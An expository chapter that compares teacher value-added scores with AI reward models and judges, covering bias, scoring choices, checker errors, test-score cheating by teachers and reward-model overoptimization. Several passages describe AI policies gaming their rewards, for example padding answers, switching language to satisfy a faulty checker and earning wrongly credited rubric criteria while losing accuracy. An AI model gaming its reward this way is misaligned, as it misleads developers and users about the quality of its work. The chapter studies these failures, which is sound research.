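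Rothstein calculated how a coefficient of 0.85 could affect dismissals. Even without chance error, more than a quarter of the teachers with scores in the bottom tenth would not belong there. With a correlation of −0.3, the share would be more than a third. With realistic chance error and three years of data, it would be nearly half.

### How much a small bias changes a ranking

Much of that last figure comes from chance error. The best reply to Rothstein's concern is that a bias of the size he estimates hardly changes a ranking that is already noisy. In the invented district from the discussion of chance error, where a one-year score has a reliability of 0.53, two teachers picked at random are in the right order 75.9 percent of the time. Adding an unrelated bias with 18 percent of the variance of true effects lowers this to 74.5 percent. A district that cares about the overall quality of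 its decisions would gain more from a second year of data than from removing all the bias.

The bias matters more as the data improve. With ten years of scores, the district would rank 90.8 percent of pairs correctly without the bias and 84.9 percent with it. It mainly harms teachers with unusual classes, such as those who specialise in advanced or struggling students. Rothstein adds that teachers who understand this have a reason to refuse classes that would hurt their scores.

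### Changing one feature of an answer

Reward models can make a similar mistake. If long answers get high rewards, the reward model may be overrating length, or the long answers may be better, just as a class with high scores may have a good teacher or students who were already ahead. To test whether the model overrates length, a researcher can make an answer longer without adding anything useful and see whether the reward changes.

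In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and language-model judges for bias toward five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and compared the models' choices with people's. The models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60 percent of pairs, and disagreed with people in about 40 percent. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) and a positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

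*RM-Bench*, which Yantao Liu and colleagues published at a 2025 conference, tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. It pairs correct answers with versions that contain a subtle error, and presents each in a concise style, a detailed style and a detailed style with formatting. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models chose the correct one only 46.6 percent of the time on average, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

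Holding quality fixed is hard because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling or make it more polite, and those changes could affect the reward. To deal with this, David Reber and colleagues rewrote each answer twice in *RATE* (2025). For example, they might have a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the short version, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites then contain the model's incidental changes, whose effects on the reward largely cancel out.

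Like a lottery, these edits can test for systematic error, but only error related to the feature that the researcher chose to change. A reward model could pass every test for length and formatting and still overrate answers that sound confident. A lottery balances classes on everything, including characteristics that nobody thought to record, but it needs many teachers and mostly gives an average, whereas an edit gives a result for each answer.

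Some of these biases start with the people who label the training data. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed a public dataset of human preferences and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only train the reward model to favour agreement more consistently.

### What being right on average is good for

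Forecast-unbiased scores support sound conclusions about groups of teachers. A district can use them, after shrinkage, to estimate how much students would gain if it replaced the lowest-scoring tenth of its teachers with average ones, because the individual errors cancel within the group. Chetty and colleagues note that a forecast bias of 10 percent would reduce the gain from such a policy by only 10 percent. The scores can therefore justify a policy based on a ranking, even though they can't show that each teacher in the bottom tenth belongs there.

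Optimization causes a further problem because it changes the group of answers being scored. Suppose a reward model measures only length, and among a policy's ordinary answers, each extra 100 words goes with 0.2 points of extra quality because fuller answers cover more of the question. A reward of 0.2 points per 100 words is then forecast unbiased, since answers with one more point of reward are one point better on average. Choosing the longest of several ordinary answers would improve quality on average. But if training teaches the policy to add 500 words of padding, the reward rises by one point with no gain in quality.

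Comparing ordinary answers, as the usual accuracy test for reward models does, could not expose this problem, but padding a few answers by hand would do so immediately. Developers therefore need to know whether a feature that raises the reward also improves quality, not only whether it correlates with quality in existing answers.

The argument that small biases barely change rankings is also weaker for reward models. If length accounts for 2 percent of the variance in rewards, it rarely decides which of two ordinary answers scores higher. But if the effect is linear, a policy that makes its answers ten standard deviations longer gains 1.4 standard deviations of reward. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent such a large change also limits real improvement.

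The teacher studies have a related limit. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that high stakes could change teachers' behaviour and make the scores less informative.

### Better controls and a few clean labels

If attenuation is the main source of bias in value-added scores, statisticians can correct it. They estimate how much luck the earlier test scores contain and increase the weight on those scores to match. In the example of the strong class, the weight rises from 0.8 to 1, the prediction rises from 58 to 60, and the teacher's 2 unearned points disappear. Staiger and colleagues propose a correction for attenuation that should give unbiased estimates if knowledge accumulates as their model assumes and students don't differ in their own growth rates. The North Carolina data fit the second condition reasonably well, but other states would have to check it.

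Developers can make a similar correction by training a reward model on edited pairs in which the exaggerated version is not the preferred one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that this cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The gap between how often the reward model and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Developers can also overcorrect for length, since some questions need a long answer.

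Both methods require someone to know where the bias comes from. An alternative is to collect a small amount of much better data and use it to estimate the errors in the rest. Angrist and colleagues did this for Boston's schools by combining conventional value-added scores, which were available for every school but biased, with results from admission lotteries, which were unbiased but noisy and available for only some schools. In their simulations, the conventional scores were useful for decisions such as closing the weakest schools, and the combined scores produced further gains.

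Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply the idea to reward models that learn from ratings of single answers, such as likes and dislikes. Earlier methods usually assumed one error rate for all the data. But people seldom disagree about an answer that ignores a clear instruction, and often disagree when one answer is practical and another is sympathetic. *CleanRM* therefore estimates a separate false-positive rate $\rho_+(x)$ and false-negative rate $\rho_-(x)$ for every answer $x$. If $r$ is the observed label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

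$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_+(x)}{1 - \rho_+(x) - \rho_-(x)}$$

The denominator is the quantity $J$ from the discussion of checker errors, now calculated for one answer. Suppose people wrongly like 30 percent of bad answers of a certain kind and wrongly dislike 10 percent of good ones, so $J$ is 0.6. A like then counts as 1.17 and a dislike as −0.5. Good answers of this kind get a like 90 percent of the time, so their corrected labels average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1. Bad ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, which is 0. The errors cancel out on average, although each corrected label is still wrong.

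When it trains the reward model, *CleanRM* corrects the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, in the same way. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the penalties when the true label is good or bad, an observed like counts as

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{\big(1-\rho_+(x)\big)\,\ell_1 - \rho_-(x)\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)}$$

and a dislike has a matching formula. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss from perfect labels, as long as the two error rates are right and add up to less than 1 for every answer.

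The noisy labels alone generally cannot reveal those rates. If 70 percent of people like a certain kind of answer, perhaps 70 percent of such answers are good, or perhaps all of them are and people are wrong 30 percent of the time. The clean labels help distinguish these possibilities. A second model estimates the two error rates from the text of each answer, and the method uses these estimates to correct the noisy labels. It then uses a technique called optimal transport to match the corrected examples with the clean ones so that the total difference in meaning and label is as small as possible. Training adjusts the estimates to minimize this total. In the experiments, *CleanRM* outperformed other methods for handling noisy labels, and the policies trained with its reward models also improved.

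The correction is least reliable for the answers that need it most. If $J$ is only 0.1 for one kind of answer, switching one label from dislike to like raises the corrected label by 10, so a few ratings can have a very large influence, and a small error in the estimated rates matters a great deal.

The result also depends on which labels count as clean. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated labelling. Repeated labelling removes chance error, but if most people prefer the more flattering of two equally good answers, a majority of ten labellers probably will too, and the method will treat that preference as the truth. Experts who check facts and ignore tone could provide better labels. They would have to keep checking new answers during training, because the policy may start writing in ways the original clean set didn't cover.

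## How far scores depend on the test and the scoring rule

Even if a district removed all the chance error and sorting bias from its teachers' scores, the scores would still depend on the test it chose. Suppose one mathematics teacher raises students' calculation skills by 0.20 standard deviations and leaves their problem solving unchanged, while a colleague does the reverse. On a test that is 70 percent calculation and 30 percent problem solving, the first teacher scores +0.14 and the colleague +0.06. On a test that is 70 percent problem solving, they swap scores. Both tests are defensible measures of mathematics, and more years of data would make each ranking more certain without resolving the disagreement between them.

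The score of teacher $j$ on test $m$ can be written as

$$s_{jm} = \theta_j + \delta_{jm} + e_{jm}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the part of the teacher's effect that every test picks up, $\delta_{jm}$ is a lasting advantage or disadvantage on this particular test, and $e_{jm}$ is chance error. Averaging over years shrinks $e$ but leaves $\delta$ alone. If a state decided that mathematics was exactly half calculation, $\delta$ would count as systematic error relative to that target. But test data can't supply the weights, so somebody has to choose them.

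### Two parts of one mathematics test

In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* (2006), Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues followed a cohort of students through middle school in a large US district. They calculated value-added scores for 37 seventh-grade and 34 eighth-grade teachers separately from two parts of the Stanford 9 mathematics test. Procedures covers computation and rounding, while Problem Solving includes measurement, algebra, statistics and geometry. Both are multiple choice, and each measures individual students with a reliability of about 0.9.

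Teachers' scores on the two parts of the test had correlations of 0.24 to 0.46 in seventh grade and 0.01 to 0.27 in eighth grade. The ranges come from 20 versions of the analysis, which combined four kinds of value-added model with five sets of control variables. In this district, changing the model or the controls affected scores much less than changing the part of the test. When the researchers used only one part, the average correlation between versions was above 0.8, and the lowest of all 760 correlations was 0.49.

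Chance error explains some of the disagreement, because the reliability of 0.9 applies to students and teachers' scores are noisier. If two measures have reliabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and unrelated errors, their observed correlation is

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. With reliabilities of 0.5, two tests of exactly the same skill would have a correlation of only 0.5. The seventh-grade results would then correspond to true correlations of 0.48 to 0.92, and the eighth-grade results to 0.02 to 0.54. Chance could therefore account for much of the disagreement in seventh grade, but not in eighth.

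Districts normally use a total score, which hides the choice of weights. Lockwood and colleagues weighted the test's two parts in six ways, from all Problem Solving to all Procedures, and checked whether each teacher was detectably above or below average. The classification was the same under every weighting for 62 percent of seventh-grade teachers and 38 percent of eighth-grade teachers. One teacher in each grade was detectably below average under one weighting and detectably above average under another.

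These figures come from about 70 teachers in one district and may not hold elsewhere. Scores on the two parts were also less correlated among the district's eighth graders (0.59) than in the publisher's national sample (0.79). Teachers may have differed in which skills they taught well, or their students may have been taking different courses.

John Papay's *Different Tests, Different Answers* (2011) compared three reading tests in a large urban district and found similar disagreement, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.58. Measurement error and the timing of the tests contributed substantially to the disagreement, but differences in content did not explain it. Timing matters because a score based on tests from one autumn to the next includes the summer after the teacher's year with the students, while a score based on tests from one spring to the next includes the summer before it.

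### Ten ways to score the same answers

After a district chooses a test, it still has to turn each student's answers into a number. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025) kept the students, questions and answers fixed and changed only the scoring. They used 18 datasets from education experiments in six countries, with nearly 86,000 respondents, and calculated value-added scores for classes or schools in ten ways.

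The simplest method takes the share of questions a student answered correctly. The others use item response theory, which estimates a student's ability $q$ from a formula for the chance of answering question $i$ correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(q-b_i)\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students, $c_i$ is the chance of a lucky guess, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With $a_i = 1$ and $c_i = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a student and a question as the two items compared.

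The one-parameter model lets only difficulty vary, so two students who get the same number of questions right on the same test receive the same score. The two-parameter model also lets $a_i$ vary, so a correct answer counts for more on a question that separates students sharply. The three-parameter model allows for guessing, so a student who has missed the easy questions gets less credit for answering a hard one correctly.

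Each model also requires a choice of how to estimate a student's ability. Maximum likelihood uses the ability that makes the student's answers most probable, while the Bayesian alternative shrinks uncertain scores towards the average. Gilbert and colleagues also tried rounding scores to whole points, as some states do, and a model that analyses the earlier and later tests together.

The gap between a class or school's highest and lowest percentile rank averaged more than 20 points, and more than half of the classes and schools fell in at least two different quarters of the ranking. In one dataset of 41 early-grade mathematics classes, the gap averaged 29 points, and 71 percent of classes fell in at least two quarters.

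The 20 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of ten results, so they overstate the effect of a typical change of method. Ten independent draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so if the results behaved like such draws, their standard deviation would be about 6.5 percentile points. An index of agreement between the ranks, on which 1 means that all ten methods agree, averaged 0.93. Even with high overall agreement, the methods can still place many classes on different sides of a cutoff.

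The joint model of both tests differed most from the others. It corrects for luck in the earlier test, as Staiger and colleagues recommend for value-added scores, so a district may have good reason to prefer it. Its drawback is that it also assumes each question works the same way in both years.

The results may also differ for state tests, which usually have more complete data. Scoring methods disagreed more in datasets where students had answered only some of the questions, and the average gap in rank grew by 0.39 points with each extra percentage point of missing answers. Gilbert and colleagues cite earlier studies of state tests with mixed results. School rankings in New York changed substantially between two scoring methods, while rankings in Colorado were fairly insensitive to how researchers linked tests across grades.

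Gilbert and colleagues propose widening the error bar. For class or school $k$, let $\hat u_{ks}$ be its value-added score under method $s$, let $\bar u_k$ be the average over all $S$ methods, and let $SE_k$ be the ordinary standard error. Then

$$d_k^2 = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(\hat u_{ks}-\bar u_k)^2, \qquad \text{adjusted } SE_k = \sqrt{SE_k^2 + d_k^2}$$

The ordinary standard error measures how much a score would vary with different students, and $d_k$ measures how much it would vary with a different scoring method. The correction raised standard errors by about 10 percent on average. For a single class, a 10 percent rise means that $d_k$ is 46 percent of the ordinary standard error, since $\sqrt{1.1^2-1}$ is 0.46.

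Adding the two variances assumes they are independent, which is only roughly true because both come from the same answers. The result also depends on which methods the analyst includes. Gilbert and colleagues suggest first agreeing on a set of plausible methods, such as the ones states use.

### What this year's test misses

All ten scoring methods measure achievement on a test at the end of the year, but parents and districts also care about what students know later and how their lives turn out. In *Making Teaching Last*, Gilraine and Pope estimate long-run value-added, which uses students' scores on later tests instead of the current year's. A teacher who crams students for the spring test gets little credit if they have forgotten the material a year later. Students assigned to teachers with high long-run scores had substantially better long-term outcomes, and in policy simulations the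 long-run scores were twice as effective as ordinary ones. The disadvantages are that districts must wait for the later tests and that later teachers also affect the results.

C. Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) estimated the effects of ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina on four outcomes other than test scores: absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to the next grade. These effects predicted high-school completion even after Jackson accounted for the same teachers' effects on test scores. Adding these effects to test-score effects more than doubled the predictable variation in teachers' longer-run effects.

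Ordinary value-added scores still capture something important. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked school records for more than a million children to tax data. They found that one year with a teacher whose value-added was a standard deviation higher raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 percent. The students were also more likely to attend college and less likely to have children as teenagers. They estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise the present value of a class's lifetime income by about $250,000. Students benefited even though roughly three-quarters of the test-score gain faded within a few years.

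The long-run results are probably the best evidence that value-added scores measure more than test preparation, but they share some of the uncertainty of the dispute over student sorting. Rothstein reproduced them in North Carolina and found that they depended too much on the control variables to support strong conclusions.

A test score can predict earnings and still be a poor way to find the teachers who raise earnings most. The expected gain from picking teachers by a score is proportional to the score's correlation with the effect that matters. As an invented example, if ordinary scores have a correlation of 0.3 with teachers' effects on later life and another measure has a correlation of 0.6, picking by ordinary scores brings a real gain, but half the gain from picking by the other measure. This is how the findings of Chetty and colleagues fit with those of Gilraine and Pope.

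### Checkers that disagree about correct answers

A mathematics checker seems to leave less room for such choices, because it only has to decide whether an answer equals the reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, and no person or other model had to judge it.

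| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

LaTeX is the usual typesetting code for mathematics. Each figure covers only the kinds of rewrite that the checker is supposed to handle. Some of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to 57.5 to 88.3 percent. The last two rows come from the same software library with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9 percent of the pairs.

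Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. Under Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the equivalent answers, but accepted all the others. It also accepted some wrong answers, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. For example, it rejects 1,001 when the correct answer is 1,000, but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

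These failures are errors, unlike the choice between Procedures and Problem Solving, because a full stop doesn't make an answer wrong. Other differences between checkers are closer to a choice of scoring rule. The share of answers in scientific notation that a checker accepted ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and each checker worked as its designers intended. A developer who wants models to follow formatting instructions may prefer a strict checker, while one who wants to measure mathematical ability needs a lenient one.

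Xin did not measure how much these differences change any model's benchmark score. The change depends on how often the model writes answers in the affected forms. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting the final answer can shift scores on one mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Two models tested with different checkers can therefore appear to differ in ability when they differ mainly in how they format answers.

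The errors can also change what a policy learns. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

### Reward models with the same accuracy and different rewards

Two reward models can fit the same human choices and still generalize differently, because there is no reference answer to tie their scores to. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data but with different random seeds, which set details such as a model's initial values. The models performed similarly on held-out data of the same kind. But when the researchers used them to train a language model or select its outputs, the new outputs could get very different rewards from different reward models, and raising one model's reward did not necessarily raise another's.

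The comparison data do not determine which trait a reward model learns to reward. If helpful answers in the training data are usually both detailed and polite, a model that rewards detail and a model that rewards politeness will predict the same winners. The two models disagree when a policy starts writing detailed, rude answers, which are rare in accuracy tests.

Benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to usefulness in training. One study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found that judges with 81 percent accuracy or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92 percent or more improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy were less informative. A checker called xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench,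 yet it trained better policies.

The ranking of evaluators also depends on the task. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs from a reward-model benchmark. CometKiwi picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the much larger GPT-4o. For German to English, CometKiwi scored 59 percent and GPT-4o 71 percent. An overall accuracy figure would not show this reversal. Gehrmann also doubts that general reward-model benchmarks are useful, because organizations want their models to behave differently, for example in when they refuse a request.

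### A judge's mistake and a rubric's omission

For open-ended tasks, developers often give a language-model judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A poor answer can then get a high score because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. For example, a rubric might have criteria for stating a drug's maximum dose and warning about alcohol. The judge misapplies it by giving full credit to an answer with only the dose. But if an answer includes both and also recommends a dangerous second drug, the judge can apply the rubric correctly and still give a high score, because no criterion covers the second drug.

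Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared both judges with three leading models that applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The weak judge agreed with the majority of the three models on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed with the majority on 92.1 percent of criteria in both subjects.

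The difference between the judges mattered more as training went on. The researchers took the criteria that the judge newly credited the policy with meeting, and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. About a third of all the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the judge had accepted an answer that met only some of them. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

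Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions in the rubric by having the same three reference models compare answers with and without it. The answers came from the original model and from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less factually correct (−0.85).

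The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to checking facts or avoiding faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem.

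Judging answers without a rubric is another scoring rule, not the truth about quality. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical rubrics written by doctors, until the end of training. Users who value completeness may prefer the HealthBench scores, while those who want short answers may prefer the judgements made without a rubric. The decline in factual correctness is harder to defend on any view of good medical advice. A better judge would not fix that decline, because the judge was already applying the rubric fairly well.

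### An error bar that includes the choice of evaluator

A standard error from one evaluator measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. It leaves out variation from the choice of evaluator, so adding questions makes it smaller even if other reasonable evaluators would give a very different result. The correction for teacher scores can be applied here, with evaluators in place of scoring methods.

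In an invented example, a developer tests a new model and its predecessor on the same 400 questions with three defensible evaluators:

| Evaluator | New model | Old model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 58% | +4 |
| B | 70% | 71% | −1 |
| C | 75% | 69% | +6 |

The new model's score has an ordinary standard error of about 2.3 points. Its three scores average 69 and have a standard deviation of 6.6, so the adjusted standard error is √(2.3² + 6.6²), or 7.0 points. With 10,000 questions, the ordinary standard error would fall below half a point, but the adjusted one would fall only to about 6.6.

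Much of that spread arises because evaluator A is stricter with both models. Value-added scores are relative to the average under each scoring method, so a method that lowers everyone's score by the same amount adds nothing to $d_k$. The equivalent for AI models is to apply the correction to the leads. These average 3 points and have a standard deviation of 3.6. If the ordinary standard error of a lead is 2 points, the adjusted one is

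$$\sqrt{2^2 + 3.6^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

A developer who used only evaluator C would report a 6-point lead with a standard error of 2, which looks like clear progress. With the adjusted standard error, the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Averaging the evaluators would reduce this uncertainty if their disagreements were independent.

Three evaluators give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the choice of evaluators matters more than how the spread is calculated. A checker that rejects answers for a trailing full stop should be repaired before it is included, because those rejections are errors rather than reasonable disagreements. The correction also misses any error that all the evaluators share. Gehrmann had language models judge whether an article supported its summary. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89 percent of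 the time, but no language model in the test matched the human labels more than 74 percent of the time. If those two were the only evaluators, their agreement would make the adjusted error bar narrow, even where both were wrong.

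## Gaming when the score becomes the target

The errors described so far would exist even if nobody reacted to the scores. Tying a teacher's job or a model's training to a score also encourages changes in behaviour, some of which raise the score without improving anything else.

Teachers under pressure to raise test results can teach better, coach students for the test, or cheat. Coaching, which is legal and common, means spending lessons on the format and likely content of one test. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, cite research on two school districts where high-stakes testing led teachers to drop original writing assignments and have students look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

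Each response leaves a different trace in later results:

| Response | Test with the stakes | Low-stakes test of the same subject | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Rises | Rises | Part of the gain lasts |
| Coaching | Rises | Rises less, or not at all | Lasts if the next test is similar |
| Cheating | Rises | No change | Gain disappears |

### Coaching and score inflation

To look for coaching, researchers usually compare a state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for schools or teachers. Baker, Barton and colleagues explain in *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers* (2010) that NAEP is hard to coach for because only a sample of students takes it, schools don't know far in advance whether they will be included, and students get different booklets that together cover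 more topics than a state test can. If the polygons on a state test are always triangles and rectangles, teachers can neglect other polygons and still raise state scores, but NAEP scores should rise less. Researchers call the difference between the two gains *score inflation*.

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, did much of the early work on score inflation. He described the "Texas miracle" of the 1990s, when minority students made large gains on the state's high-stakes test but much smaller ones on NAEP, as Education Week reported in 2008. In 1998, Koretz and Sheila Barron found that Kentucky's gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. If NAEP captured all the real learning, about three-quarters of the gain on the state test was inflation. Brian Jacob later found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing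 systems, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*.

However, NAEP may miss some real learning, because a school that teaches its state's curriculum well may improve on topics that NAEP hardly covers. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares NAEP with state tests on ten dimensions, and a difference on any of them could make the trends diverge even without coaching. There are also few studies, partly because officials often refused when Koretz and other researchers asked to examine a state's results.

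Stakes have also produced some real learning. Baker and colleagues, who oppose heavy use of test scores, cite a careful study of the No Child Left Behind law that found noticeable gains in fourth-grade mathematics, smaller gains in eighth-grade mathematics and none in reading. In an experiment in rural Uganda, Gilligan et al. (2018) paid sixth-grade teachers bonuses based on how each student performed against comparable students in other schools. Attendance two school years later rose from 56 to 60 percent, and from 57 to 64 percent in schools that had mathematics textbooks for that grade, gains that drilling for a test would not produce by itself.

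### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The best estimate of how often teachers cheat comes from *Rotten Apples* (2003), in which Jacob and Levitt searched more than 40,000 Chicago classes for those that showed two signs of cheating. They had every answer that students in grades three to seven gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000.

One sign is a large gain that disappears. If $g_t$ is the percentile rank of a class's gain this year, from 0 to 1, and $g_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same students' gain next year, the measure is

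$$g_t^2 + (1-g_{t+1})^2$$

A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year scores 1.71. A class that falls only to the 60th, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, scores 1.06.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers. Many students may give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or a class may miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Either sign can occur by chance, but in honest classes the two are only weakly related. The share of classes with a vanishing gain rose only slightly with suspiciousness among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but steeply among those with the most suspicious patterns. Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

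That figure is probably too low. When the researchers altered six answers for half the students in a class, their method caught the change less than 60 percent of the time. When they altered three answers for a quarter of the students, it caught the change 4 percent of the time. When an honest teacher raised scores by six questions for half the class, it gave a false alarm 2 percent of the time.

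In 2002, Chicago let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The reading gains since the previous spring were:

| Type of class | Official test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
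| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3. Classes in the first row lost their whole advantage on the retest, while those in the third row kept theirs, so a large gain alone was poor evidence of cheating.

Cheating also increased when low scores had consequences. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students read at the national norm, and it stopped promoting students who failed to reach minimum scores. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by 0.65, from a baseline of 1.1 percent. Classes above the average showed no significant change. Those increases are large given that neither policy directly affected teachers' pay and the city did not close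 and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period.

### Organized cheating in Atlanta

State investigators found cheating on the 2009 state test in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reviewed over 800,000 documents, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed, according to the text of the investigators' report, which the newspaper published. The misconduct went back as far as 2001.

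The 56 schools were not a random sample, so the figures don't give a rate for the district. One teacher told investigators that she cheated because she feared retaliation if she refused, which shows that managers can turn professional norms against honesty. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), from the Office of Governor Nathan Deal, pointed to the harm to students, who moved up a grade without having mastered the material while their parents saw false results.

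### How value-added scores change the incentives

None of this evidence on coaching and cheating comes from teacher value-added scores. In Chicago the stakes applied to schools and students, and Jacob and Levitt could not link classes to individual teachers. The Atlanta case and the NAEP comparisons concern results on state tests. Teachers judged on value-added scores have similar reasons to coach and cheat, but these scores also depend on the previous year's test, which changes who gains and who loses.

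Suppose a fourth-grade teacher alters answer sheets and raises the class's scores by 10 points. If the value-added model gives earlier scores a weight of 0.7, its predictions for those students in fifth grade rise by 7 points. The students know no more than before, so the fifth-grade teacher's value-added score falls by 7 points. If every teacher in the school inflates scores by 10 points every year, each gains 10 points and loses 7, ending up only 3 points ahead of honest teachers elsewhere. An honest teacher in that school ends up 7 points behind those same teachers.

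Some districts might avoid this by testing in both autumn and spring. Baker and colleagues argue that teachers could then raise their value-added scores by trying less hard for good results in September. The incentive is plausible, but they offer no data on how often teachers act on it.

Coaching is also harder to detect in value-added scores than in state averages, because relative scores don't change if all teachers coach equally well. Taylor found a modest rise in value-added in Tennessee, which is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it could reflect better teaching, coaching or both.

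### Measuring overoptimization

In AI training, the counterpart of score inflation is overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the standard early measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), first released in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90 percent of them. They then optimized a policy against each small model and used the large one to track the true score.

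The true score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these formulas fit the true score $R$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it down, and each method has its own values for them. For best-of-$n$ sampling, true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, true quality falls to 1.16, although the winning answer's reward is higher. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with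 up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with 60,000.

The large reward model always labelled the better answer as the winner, so the labels contained no random mistakes. The decline came from the difference between the small models and the large one. As the discussion of the winner's curse showed, selecting on normally distributed chance error reduces the gain but does not lower true quality.

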